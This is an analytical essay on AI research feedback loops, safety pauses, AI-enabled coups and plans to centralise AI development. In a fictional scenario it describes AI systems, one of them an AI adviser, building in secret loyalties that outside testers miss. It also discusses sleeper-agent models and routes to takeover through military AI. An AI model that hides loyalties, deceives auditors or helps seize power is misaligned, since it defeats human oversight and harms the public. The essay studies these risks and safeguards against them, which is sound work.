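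Other measures vary widely. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, though more code is not the same as more progress. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, but technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Its 2025 models did better half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

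METR also tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times as fast over 82 steps. METR started six AI models from a highly tuned version and let each spend up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. People had needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at METR's assumed wage, for each 1 per cent improvement.

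Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The agents could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's computing power, no agent can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. And if AI speeds up only one of two necessary parts of training, the other part eventually takes nearly all the time.

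### How close is the feedback loop to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to combine evidence of this kind into one test. They estimate that each extra ECI point must make research about 15 per cent more productive before progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips.

To sustain the acceleration, each ECI point that models gain must increase research effort by roughly 15 per cent. This figure follows from two estimates. First, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which implies an *r* of about 1. Second, models gain about 6.5 ECI points each time algorithmic efficiency becomes 2.7 times as high, so those 6.5 points must also make research effort about 2.7 times as large.

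To see whether AI meets this threshold, the paper compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. If research productivity rose fourfold between them, as the reports from Anthropic's staff suggest, it rose by 9 per cent per point. To meet the threshold, it would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

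The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort grows at the same rate as before, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent per point implied by a fourfold gain would pass it. But a fourfold gain is probably too high. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, implies 4 per cent per point, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster and efficiency is not, the threshold is higher.

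In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence so far shows no such acceleration, but it comes mostly from the companies themselves. A leader that passed the threshold with an unreleased model could know months before anyone else.

Even a strong loop might improve only some abilities. Code is easy to test, so AI can practise programming without outside help, but a plan to win over an army is much harder to test inside a data centre. Tom Reed argues in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* that AI can become good at general problem-solving only through slow, expensive work in the real world. If he is right, a leader would have to deploy its models widely to improve them, and followers could then study and distil them. However, hacking is similar enough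 to programming that a leader might pull far ahead in it even if its models improved little at anything else.

### Pauses and the leader's margin

Both leading American companies slowed down in 2026 because of safety concerns. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, and in December Amodei announced that the company would delay its next frontier model by at least six more weeks.

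If the leader stops for six weeks and a follower four months behind keeps going at the leader's old pace, the lag falls to about 11 weeks. If that pace is 15 ECI points a year, the leader loses less than two points of its advantage. At ten times that rate, it would lose 17 points of a 50-point lead. The leader would therefore be most reluctant to pause when its AI was improving fastest, which may also be when it most needs time for safety work.

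Anthropic's delay probably sets it back less than this calculation suggests. A company can keep testing ideas and preparing data while it postpones a training run, so the later model may be better than the one it had planned. Followers also learn less while the leader releases nothing new. But models at the top of ECI have stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could mean Anthropic loses a turn in first place, most likely to OpenAI or Google.

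OpenAI's September pause could have a larger effect than a training-only pause of the same length, because it also covered tool use. Agents need tools to write and run code, so a company that pauses tool use loses much of its automated research until the pause ends. The loss is greater for a company that has automated more of its research.

The Chinese followers kept working during the American pauses. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, with a lag at release 31 days shorter than K3's. The pauses may have shortened the lag, but three months of extra post-training also helped, and we cannot separate the two effects from the dates. Meanwhile, chip shortages and tighter defences against distillation were tending to lengthen the lag.

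If leader and follower both stop for six weeks, the capability gap stays the same, but it is hard for either side to know that the other has really stopped. Kokotajlo and his co-authors address this in *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence that he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. In the plan, the United States and China become highly transparent about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. The transparency would have to cover research inside companies as well as large training runs, because otherwise a company could publicly stop training while its AI researchers kept improving its software.

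## The AI-enabled coup: turning a lead into force

A group with a large lead in AI still has to turn that lead into control of a state. It must command enough weapons and stop the rest of the armed forces from intervening. The takeover itself might take only days, but preparing for it could take years. Many of the steps don't require a lead over rival AI developers.

### Nathan Reeves and Project Prometheus

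Forethought illustrates the danger with a fictional scenario. In 2030 the American government merges frontier AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

He then fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he orders his AI workforce to do it. Outside organisations test the systems but don't detect the secret loyalty, because Prometheus is far ahead of everyone else. The armed forces begin using drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders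 combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Few of these steps depend on a lead over every rival:

| Step | Does it need a lead? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reeves takes charge of the merged project | No | The government appoints him |
| AI replaces the researchers | No | Any developer whose AI can do research could do the same |
| The adviser suggests hidden loyalties | No | Reeves must be its only user, but a rival could have an equally good adviser |
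| The AI workforce builds them in | No | It needs control of the training and no human colleagues who would notice |
| Outside testers miss them | Mostly yes | Testers with comparable AI would have a better chance of finding them |
| The armed forces adopt the systems | Partly | With several good suppliers they could divide their orders, but they might not |
| Robots surround the White House | No | The robots already obey Reeves |

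A rival could therefore do most to stop Reeves before the armed forces adopted his systems. If it caught up a year later, it could still warn people, but somebody would have to believe the warning and be able to switch the robots off.

The rival would also need access. A Chinese developer with equally good AI could not normally inspect American military software, and American officials might dismiss anything it claimed to have found. An American competitor would be more credible, but in this story the government has merged the competitors into Prometheus.

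### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The scenario combines the three risk factors that Forethought identifies, one of which is AI openly loyal to a single leader. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or carry it out badly. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI would no longer need their consent.

This could happen without a plot. Forethought imagines a company that trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. Some employees want it to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers argue that this would make it less productive. If the managers prevail, the AI would agree to build hidden loyalties into the next model, so long as no law forbade it. Similarly, an army in a hurry might train robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling what they should do when the two conflict.

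Better rules for robots are hard to write because courts, legislators and the president may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis. If robots deferred to a committee on such questions, the committee could use them to stage a coup.

Hidden loyalties are a separate risk factor. An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users but works for somebody else. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents", which are models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought thinks it would be very difficult today to build a hidden loyalty into a major model without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work by many people. Automated research would let an executive do it without involving those people.

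Detection may also improve. 80,000 Hours suggests that testers could try a model in a very wide range of situations, study its internal workings, or find the unusual training data that a hidden loyalty requires. But these methods work only if the developer gives testers enough access and the testers' own AI is good enough.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the best AI capabilities in hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. Executives could demand versions without safeguards or monitoring, for example by arguing that these slow them down. Hidden loyalties can also create exclusive access, because a secretly loyal model could give its master its best work and everyone else slightly worse advice. Customers would then wrongly believe they had the same capabilities.

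### Which routes would rivals block?

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Comparable AI companies would help against some of them much more than others:

| Route | How it works | What comparable rivals could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI obeys one leader, even when the order is illegal | Expose the flaw or refuse to supply such systems | Overrule the leader |
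| Hidden loyalties | Military AI secretly obeys somebody outside the chain of command | Audit the systems and supply some of the force | Inspect systems without permission |
| Hacking | Attackers disable some military AI and take over the rest | Find and repair flaws first | Make the armed forces install the repairs |
| Secret build-up | A group designs and makes its own weapons | Warn what such AI could build and help governments look for it | Enter private factories |

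Competition between AI companies offers the least protection against a flawed command structure. Five companies could have equally good AI and all sell robots that obey the president. If one refused, the armed forces could buy from the other four. The useful safeguards are within the armed forces, such as dividing command of the robots among many officers or requiring several people to approve a large operation. Forethought also suggests off-switches that don't depend on the AI's own judgement, and tentatively proposes barring autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

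Using several suppliers would help more against hidden loyalties. If three suppliers each provided a third of the robots, one treacherous supplier would control only that third and could face resistance from the rest. However, all three might use the same company's AI to design their robots, and that company could then compromise every robot in the force.

Hacking depends more on a lead, because defenders with comparable AI can look for the same flaws. They might still lose, because the attacker could find a flaw first. The danger is greater if the same AI designed most of the army's systems, because those systems would probably share weaknesses.

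Of the four routes, only a secret build-up doesn't require the armed forces to have automated first. It also depends most on an enormous lead, because a private group would have to produce weapons good enough to defeat a state. A government with comparable AI could design countermeasures, and even without AI it could look for unusual factories.

AI could also help with a more traditional coup. In another of Forethought's hypothetical cases, officers can choose between several AI advisers, but most use the one that is slightly better. A few plotters hack it and make it tell its users that the army already supports a coup. The other advisers are comparable, but they offer no protection because hardly anyone consults them.

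### How a few soldiers can be enough

Plotters may not need to control most of an army. Forethought says a few battalions have been enough in past coups, citing three examples from Erica De Bruin's 2020 book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

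The coup in Gabon took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as Forethought says, and French troops restored M'Ba within days. It shows that a small force can seize a government, but not that it can keep power. Ghana is a better example, because Jerry Rawlings, who led the coup there, held power for the next 19 years. But he had ruled the country before and had support among ordinary soldiers, so he did not rely on ten men alone. None of the three countries was an established democracy, where successful coups are very rare.

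A small force can succeed in a coup because other soldiers decide what to do partly by guessing what everyone else will do. Davidson explains this in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Suppose an army has 20 regiments and plotters control two. Each of the other 18 will fight only if it expects at least five others to join it. If the plotters convince them all that nobody else will resist, all 18 stay in their barracks, although they outnumber the plotters nine to one.

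AI could make this kind of deception much easier, by faking orders or flooding officers with false reports. But automation could also make it harder, because robots don't fear dying on the losing side. Robots that reliably followed the law might resist a coup even if no one else did. Plotters would have to take control of those robots or disable them. Disabling them may be easier, and would leave a small force loyal to the plotters unopposed.

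### Days for software, years for factories

How long it takes to turn an AI lead into force depends mostly on how much of the necessary force already exists. A leader who already commands an automated army needs only to give the order. Someone who has to hack that army needs time to find its security flaws, but could then attack many systems at once. A group with no weapons needs designs, materials, factories and tests.

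Better AI shortens some of this work far more than the rest. Suppose a new drone force would normally take two years to design, 18 months to build factories for, and six months to produce and test. If AI made the design 20 times faster and everything else 1.5 times faster, the total would fall from 48 months to about 17:

$$\frac{24}{20} + \frac{18}{1.5} + \frac{6}{1.5} = 17.2 \text{ months}.$$

These figures are illustrative, but 17 months is longer than any lag between American and Chinese models that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. If the group already owned suitable factories, the total would fall to about five months, which is shorter than the average Chinese lag of seven months.

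Forethought's argument for a fast build-up relies on factories of this kind. In its scenario, a company's AI invents years' worth of technology in months, and the company builds a huge industrial base of factories and general-purpose robots. Its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones only when the government tries to break the company up. This last stage is quick because the company has already done the slow work, legally and in public.

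The case for speed also rests on cheap robot labour. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once robots are mass-produced. Robots that cheap could build factories around the clock. But somebody must first build the robot factories, which would give a government time to notice and respond.

The routes to a coup that use military AI depend on armed forces adopting it first. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast of a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. An automated army would require far more than one such weapon. A war or the threat of one could speed up adoption, and would also give armed forces a reason to skip safety checks.

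Slow adoption makes hidden loyalties more likely to be discovered. If a leader hides a loyalty in a model in January, a rival four months behind may be able to detect it in May, provided it can examine the model. If the army takes two years to put its robots into service, the loyalty has to stay hidden from much better auditors than existed in January. The leader could update the model to hide the loyalty better, but every update is another chance for someone to catch it. A persistent lead would therefore help only if auditors always had to use older AI than the leader's.

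### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would change the world this quickly. In their 2025 essay, they distinguish capability from power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes this distinction as their answer to vague talk of superintelligence. For example, an AI system might plan a military campaign brilliantly but have no authority over any soldiers. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that they therefore look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation as well as in the models.

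They also expect adoption to be slow. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use and adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so he expects the largest effects to take decades. Self-driving cars took many years to get from impressive demonstrations to public roads. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners reorganised them around it.

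This argument concerns how societies use AI, so better models alone would not refute it. In a September 2025 follow-up to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. For the same reason, the much stronger models of 2026 do not settle the matter.

Their critics answer that some organisations will move much faster than the average. dkalish argues that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will overcome many of the usual obstacles. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, the first being that adoption will be slow. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that adoption will be slow in fields where mistakes are dangerous, but rejects the comparison with ordinary technologies.

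The objection is strongest against the routes that need factories or an automated army, since armed forces have good reason to be careful with weapons that choose their own targets. It is weaker against a traditional coup in which plotters hack the army's communications to make resistance seem hopeless, because they would not have to wait for the army to automate. They also wouldn't need hospitals, banks and schools to adopt AI first, and are unlikely to wait until their AI is certified as safe.

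Slow adoption can delay defenders as much as attackers. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula, the leader wins if the attack time is less than the lag plus the defence time. With an attack time of three months, a lag of four and a defence time of two, the leader wins by three months. If slow adoption adds a year to both the attack and the defence, the leader still wins by three months. Slow adoption is reassuring only if it delays attackers more than defenders.

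The distinction between capability and power also applies less to coups than to AI escaping human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI. But a president or company head already has some of the power that a model lacks, and could use the model to get more.

### Relying on the leader for protection

A company might gain coercive power without attacking anyone. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Ajeya Cotra argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use it to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to spot fraud, and police to stop assassinations by drone.

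This is fairly safe while several companies offer comparable protection. But if one company pulled far ahead, other companies' AI might be too weak to defend against its AI, and we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", as Cotra writes. The police and armed forces would then depend on a single supplier. If its AI were loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

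This route does depend on a large lead. A company slightly ahead of its rivals could charge high prices or threaten to withdraw its service, but customers could switch to a product that was nearly as good. Whether that product would be good enough again depends on how easy attack is compared with defence.

Cotra considers keeping several companies level in AI capabilities, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would have to check that the companies complied.

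A duty to sell would have stopped Anthropic from restricting access to Claude Mythos, so such a duty could give many more people dangerous hacking abilities. It also would not give customers as many chips as the company has. But it would make it much harder for a developer to get far ahead in secret, and rivals could begin learning from each model as soon as its developer started using it.

### Concentration without a coup

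Rose Hadshar, one of the Forethought authors, thinks power could become extremely concentrated while elections continue as normal. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she imagines an America in which almost nobody has a job and voters choose between candidates offering different state handouts. Parties use AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, so voters can only choose between people those companies approve of. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes.

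The main cause would be that people lose their value as workers. Governments have a financial reason to look after citizens whose work pays for the state. If AI companies provided most government revenue, that reason would disappear, much as it can in countries that depend on oil. Strikes would not help either if AI could do the strikers' work.

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours gives a more detailed story, in which a fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029. Its rivals, including some in China, do the same within months. The American government fears China, so it puts all the country's AI development under a council of nine. Apex gets three of the seats and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

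By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger is blocked. Citizens ask their AI advisers, most of which come from Apex or Paradox, and are told that the merger is in the national interest. The proposal fails. By 2035 company executives could seize control outright, but they already get the decisions they want.

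In this story, AI capabilities spread quickly between companies and countries, but most people still lose power. More competition would give citizens less biased advice, but it would not make their labour valuable again. Cheap AI from many suppliers might even replace workers faster.

This account is speculative, and it depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect. Hadshar says she would not be very concerned if AI stayed at the level it had reached when she gave the interview. Almost everyone would lose out if a small group monopolised power, including many people who are rich and powerful now, so they have good reason to prevent it. She replies that they might not notice in time, or might accept large payments instead of power. One of her remedies is to give legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the best AI, so that the people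 who check power have it as well as the companies that compete for power.

### Countries that import AI

Countries that use frontier AI without building it could face these dangers first. Their governments cannot easily inspect a foreign model, and its safeguards may reflect the laws and worries of the country that made it. A model that refuses to help with a coup in Washington might not detect one elsewhere. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on a protection against mass surveillance that covered Americans but not people in other countries.

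A foreign developer or government could supply AI to a small group in return for minerals, market access or political support. Foreign companies have strengthened governments against their opponents before. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. In the 1950s the United Fruit Company, an American business with huge landholdings in Guatemala, lobbied for action against the country's elected government, which the CIA then helped to overthrow.

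Coups are also more likely in some of these countries. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* compares 150 countries over four decades and finds that military influence in government is the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next factor. Countries that have had a recent coup are also at higher risk. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have all had coups since 2020, and none of them builds frontier AI.

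The claim that importers will be hit first is plausible for surveillance, propaganda and tracking opponents, because none of these needs the best model or an automated army. It is less convincing for a coup that relies on robots, since the richest armed forces will probably buy robots first.

Competition between American and Chinese developers would give an importing government more suppliers to choose from, but its citizens might have no say in what it bought. Open-weight models would let opposition groups and journalists use good AI without a foreign company's permission. But the government could download the same models, remove their safeguards and run them on far more chips.

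## Proposals for a single AI project: spread as a reason to centralise

Cheap, widely available AI could lead governments to create the monopoly its spread was supposed to prevent. If small groups could use AI to make weapons that nobody can defend against, states would have good reason to deny them that AI, and might need to hold the strongest AI themselves to enforce the ban. Some writers accept such a monopoly as the lesser danger. Others want to keep several developers and share access to their models more carefully.

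### From easy weapons to a state monopoly

The argument goes back to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government might ban nuclear physics, but students would guess why, and scientists abroad would rediscover the method. The government would then have to confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informants, police raids and constant digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, society splits into factions that fight civil wars with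 nuclear weapons.

According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking even the most widely supported laws, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that nobody should be confident it is false.

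The forum essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* applies this reasoning to AI. It predicts that advanced AI will make some extremely destructive weapons cheap and that better algorithms will make the AI cheaper to train, so the longer governments wait, the more people they will have to watch. It also predicts that the United States and China will nationalise the first superintelligence projects and then stop everyone else from building their own, perhaps by taking over the whole AI supply chain. The public could still use AI, for example to develop medicines, but only versions that the authorities had prevented from designing weapons.

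The author thinks most people might live well under this arrangement. Superintelligent AI would make goods so cheap that a few mildly generous rulers could support everybody, and they could threaten to retaliate if other rulers tried to stop them. But this protection requires several rulers who can each hurt the others, so it would not work if one person held all the power.

A commenter replied that powerful people also enjoy dominating others. They argued that ordinary people gained political influence because firearms let them threaten their rulers, so cheap weapons that can harm a strong state without defeating it are desirable. Firearms are a poor comparison for an engineered disease, which would mostly kill other ordinary people.

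### Is attack easier than defence?

The number of groups with a dangerous capability matters because only one of them has to use it. Suppose *n* groups have it, each has a chance *p* of attempting an attack in a given year, and defences stop a share *d* of attempts. If the groups act independently, the chance of at least one successful attack that year is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n.$$

If *p* is one in a thousand and there is no defence, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.5 per cent with five groups and 63 per cent with a thousand. If defences stop 99 per cent of attempts, the chance with a thousand groups falls to 1 per cent. Wide access is therefore tolerable if defences can become that good, and the case for a monopoly depends on the assumption that they won't.

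The forum essay gives reasons to expect defences to fail. Defenders must cover every weakness because an attacker can concentrate on one. Someone could release two pandemics at once, or avoid missile defences by hiding a nuclear bomb in a shipping container. Screening DNA orders and monitoring sewage might contain an ordinary engineered disease but not mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). The essay adds that a single cheap weapon with no defence against it would be enough to make wide access disastrous.

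These examples don't show that attack is easier in general. The commenter argues that biological weapons act slowly and that drone swarms can stop other drone swarms. In software, a head start like Project Glasswing's can let defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. The advantage may lie with attackers in biology and with defenders in hacking.

If so, governments could restrict the dangerous ability and leave most AI alone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. A developer could also leave weapons knowledge out of a model, as Moonshot did with some hacking data. The objection, on the essay's view, would probably be that a sufficiently general AI could work out the missing knowledge or invent weapons that no regulator had thought of. This is plausible for superintelligence, but evidence from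 current models does not establish it.

### Who could enforce a monopoly?

A ban on training dangerous models gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The estimates of falling training costs imply that a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in roughly one to four years. Regulators could watch the few companies that can spend $1 billion, but many more organisations can spend $10 million. A ban would also come too late for any model whose weights were already public.

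Encryption is a discouraging precedent for containing AI. Until the 1970s, governments kept most advanced work on codes secret. Academics then published strong methods, and personal computers became fast enough to run them. The United States failed to contain software that people wanted and could copy, and it gave up most of its export controls on encryption around 2000.

Chips offer a better point of control. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. The dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Regulators could give every advanced chip an identity number and record who owns it. They could check its location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply, since a chip smuggled to China would answer slightly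 later than one in Europe. Future chips might stop working without regular approval.

These measures work best against very large training runs on new chips. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make less sense if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could train a model across many scattered sites. Older chips would also lack the new controls.

The weakest step in the argument is from enforcement to monopoly. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have no nuclear weapons, and the states that support them are rivals. Similarly, several governments that control the chip supply could keep their AI projects separate and still refuse to sell to anyone who breaks the rules. The argument is stronger if enforcers must find hidden laboratories or disable another country's superintelligence, because they might then need better AI than their targets have. Even so,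 two or more states could share the task, as the essay assumes.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Governments could also centralise AI to win a race. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its proposal for this reason rather than out of fear of terrorists. Its *2024 Report to Congress* put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) first among 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human ability in every kind of mental work and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

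They recommended that the government be able to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, with funding from Congress. The secretary of defence would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, so suppliers would put orders for it ahead of their other business.

The commission did not specify who would control the resulting models or how many frontier projects would remain. It wanted contracts with more than one company, so the programme could have funded several competing developers or put them all under one director, as Groves was for the atomic bomb project. The programme's name suggests a single director, but the proposed measures are compatible with either arrangement.

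### An allied partnership in five phases

Belfield proposes a much more detailed plan. Countries would first regulate their own frontier developers, for example by requiring a risk assessment before each large training run. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would make these rules consistent across countries and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to any country without certified rules.

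The United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies would meanwhile build frontier AI together:

| Phase | What would happen | Western frontier projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Members settle funding, partners and sites, and order the next generation of chips in advance | Unchanged |
| 2. Pilot | The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model | Existing ones plus the pilot |
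| 3. Expansion | Members pay for larger clusters if the pilot succeeds | Existing ones plus the partnership |
| 4. Absorption | Manufacturers sell the best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it | From perhaps four to perhaps one |
| 5. Agreements with adversaries | Rivals monitor the project under arms-control rules | Perhaps one |

Private frontier projects would remain legal, but by the fourth phase they might be unable to buy the chips they need. Companies could still train smaller models or adapt the partnership's models.

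The American government would probably make the final decisions, after notifying or consulting its allies and the companies. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies help pay and receive different levels of access. Users in member countries could use the model through a central service, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, much as an enrichment plant supplies fuel to nuclear power stations.

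In his own judgement, this partnership would be more legitimate, safer, more peaceful and more resistant to misuse than a purely private or purely national project, but less feasible than either. He argues that allies would ask questions, share information and be able to withdraw, which would make it harder for an American leader to launch a secret attack.

The threat to withdraw would be strongest at the start, when the project needed Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. It would weaken as the plan succeeded, because the clusters would be in the United States under American guard, and an ally that left after the fourth phase might find that no other frontier project existed. A veto over large training runs would protect allies better. Belfield describes how chips could enforce one by starting a run only after every party had approved it, but he expects allies to be consulted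 rather than given formal decision-making rights.

His plan would exclude China because he considers a joint project with it neither feasible nor desirable. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers broader collaboration, with a group of governments developing AGI together. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty. Another, *AGI and World Government*, warns that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. An international project would therefore need rules for sharing power in place before it built AGI.

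### The case against one Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. With no Western competitors, fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And because there is only one president, a single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than any one of several would.

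Supporters of a single project reply that it could be safer because it would end the race between Western companies. Forethought agrees that racing would decrease, but thinks regulation could achieve much of the same benefit. Companies can also compete to look safer by publishing safety research or examining one another's models.

Centralising could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American chips might widen the lead and give the project time to pause for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically difficult for a project created to beat China.

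Centralising involves a similar trade-off for secrecy. A single project would need fewer security systems than five, and could get more help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. Forethought expects a single project to reduce theft by weaker groups more reliably than theft by China, which has the resources to keep trying.

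A well-designed single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. It could also publish risk assessments and accept limits on lobbying. However, its managers or the government could later abandon these rules. Without rivals, the project would not have to offer good products to survive, so it would share its models only as long as somebody forced it to. The researchers had seen no design robust enough to solve this problem.

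They also reject the claim that one project is inevitable. If selling AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, two companies can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can meet their national security needs through contracts and regulation, without merging the companies. But the researchers might change their minds if only a single project could protect its weights, or if the danger from AI takeover or widely available weapons outweighed the danger from concentrated power.

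### Several developers with shared access

One compromise would keep several developers and give other institutions access to the developers' strongest models. Courts and legislatures need advice that doesn't come only from the president's AI, for instance when they assess an emergency order. Auditors need to examine the weights and training data for hidden loyalties. Allies need copies that the supplier cannot switch off, or at least a second supplier. All of them need enough chips to run the models at a serious scale.

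Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The developer could also have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips.

The earlier estimate was that models gain about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. If extra chips help as much as better algorithms, a tenfold difference is worth roughly 15 points, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. Most rivals are already closer than that, so this rule would change little today. It would matter if automated research gave a leader a 50-point advantage, because the leader would have to sell models that reduced the gap to about 15. Regulators would need to know about unreleased models, because otherwise the leader could hide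 its best one.

Armed forces could support the same balance by buying from several developers. An army might use its contracts to cap each supplier's share of its robots and require a different company to audit each system. This costs more, because the army must make several systems work together and train people on each one.

Wider access creates more opportunities for misuse and theft. A court that can use a frontier hacking model has to protect it from criminals, foreign spies and its own staff. Governments could reduce the danger by checking users, recording what they do and withholding abilities that their work doesn't require. A judge doesn't need help designing a virus, for example, but an auditor of military software does need a model that can hack, so the risk cannot be removed completely. Giving a few hundred vetted institutions access would still add far less risk than releasing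 the weights publicly, but the vetting authority could exclude its critics.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models when there is no good alternative can make their use harder to see without reducing the risk in proportion. Users may move to smuggled chips, foreign services or models on their own computers. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

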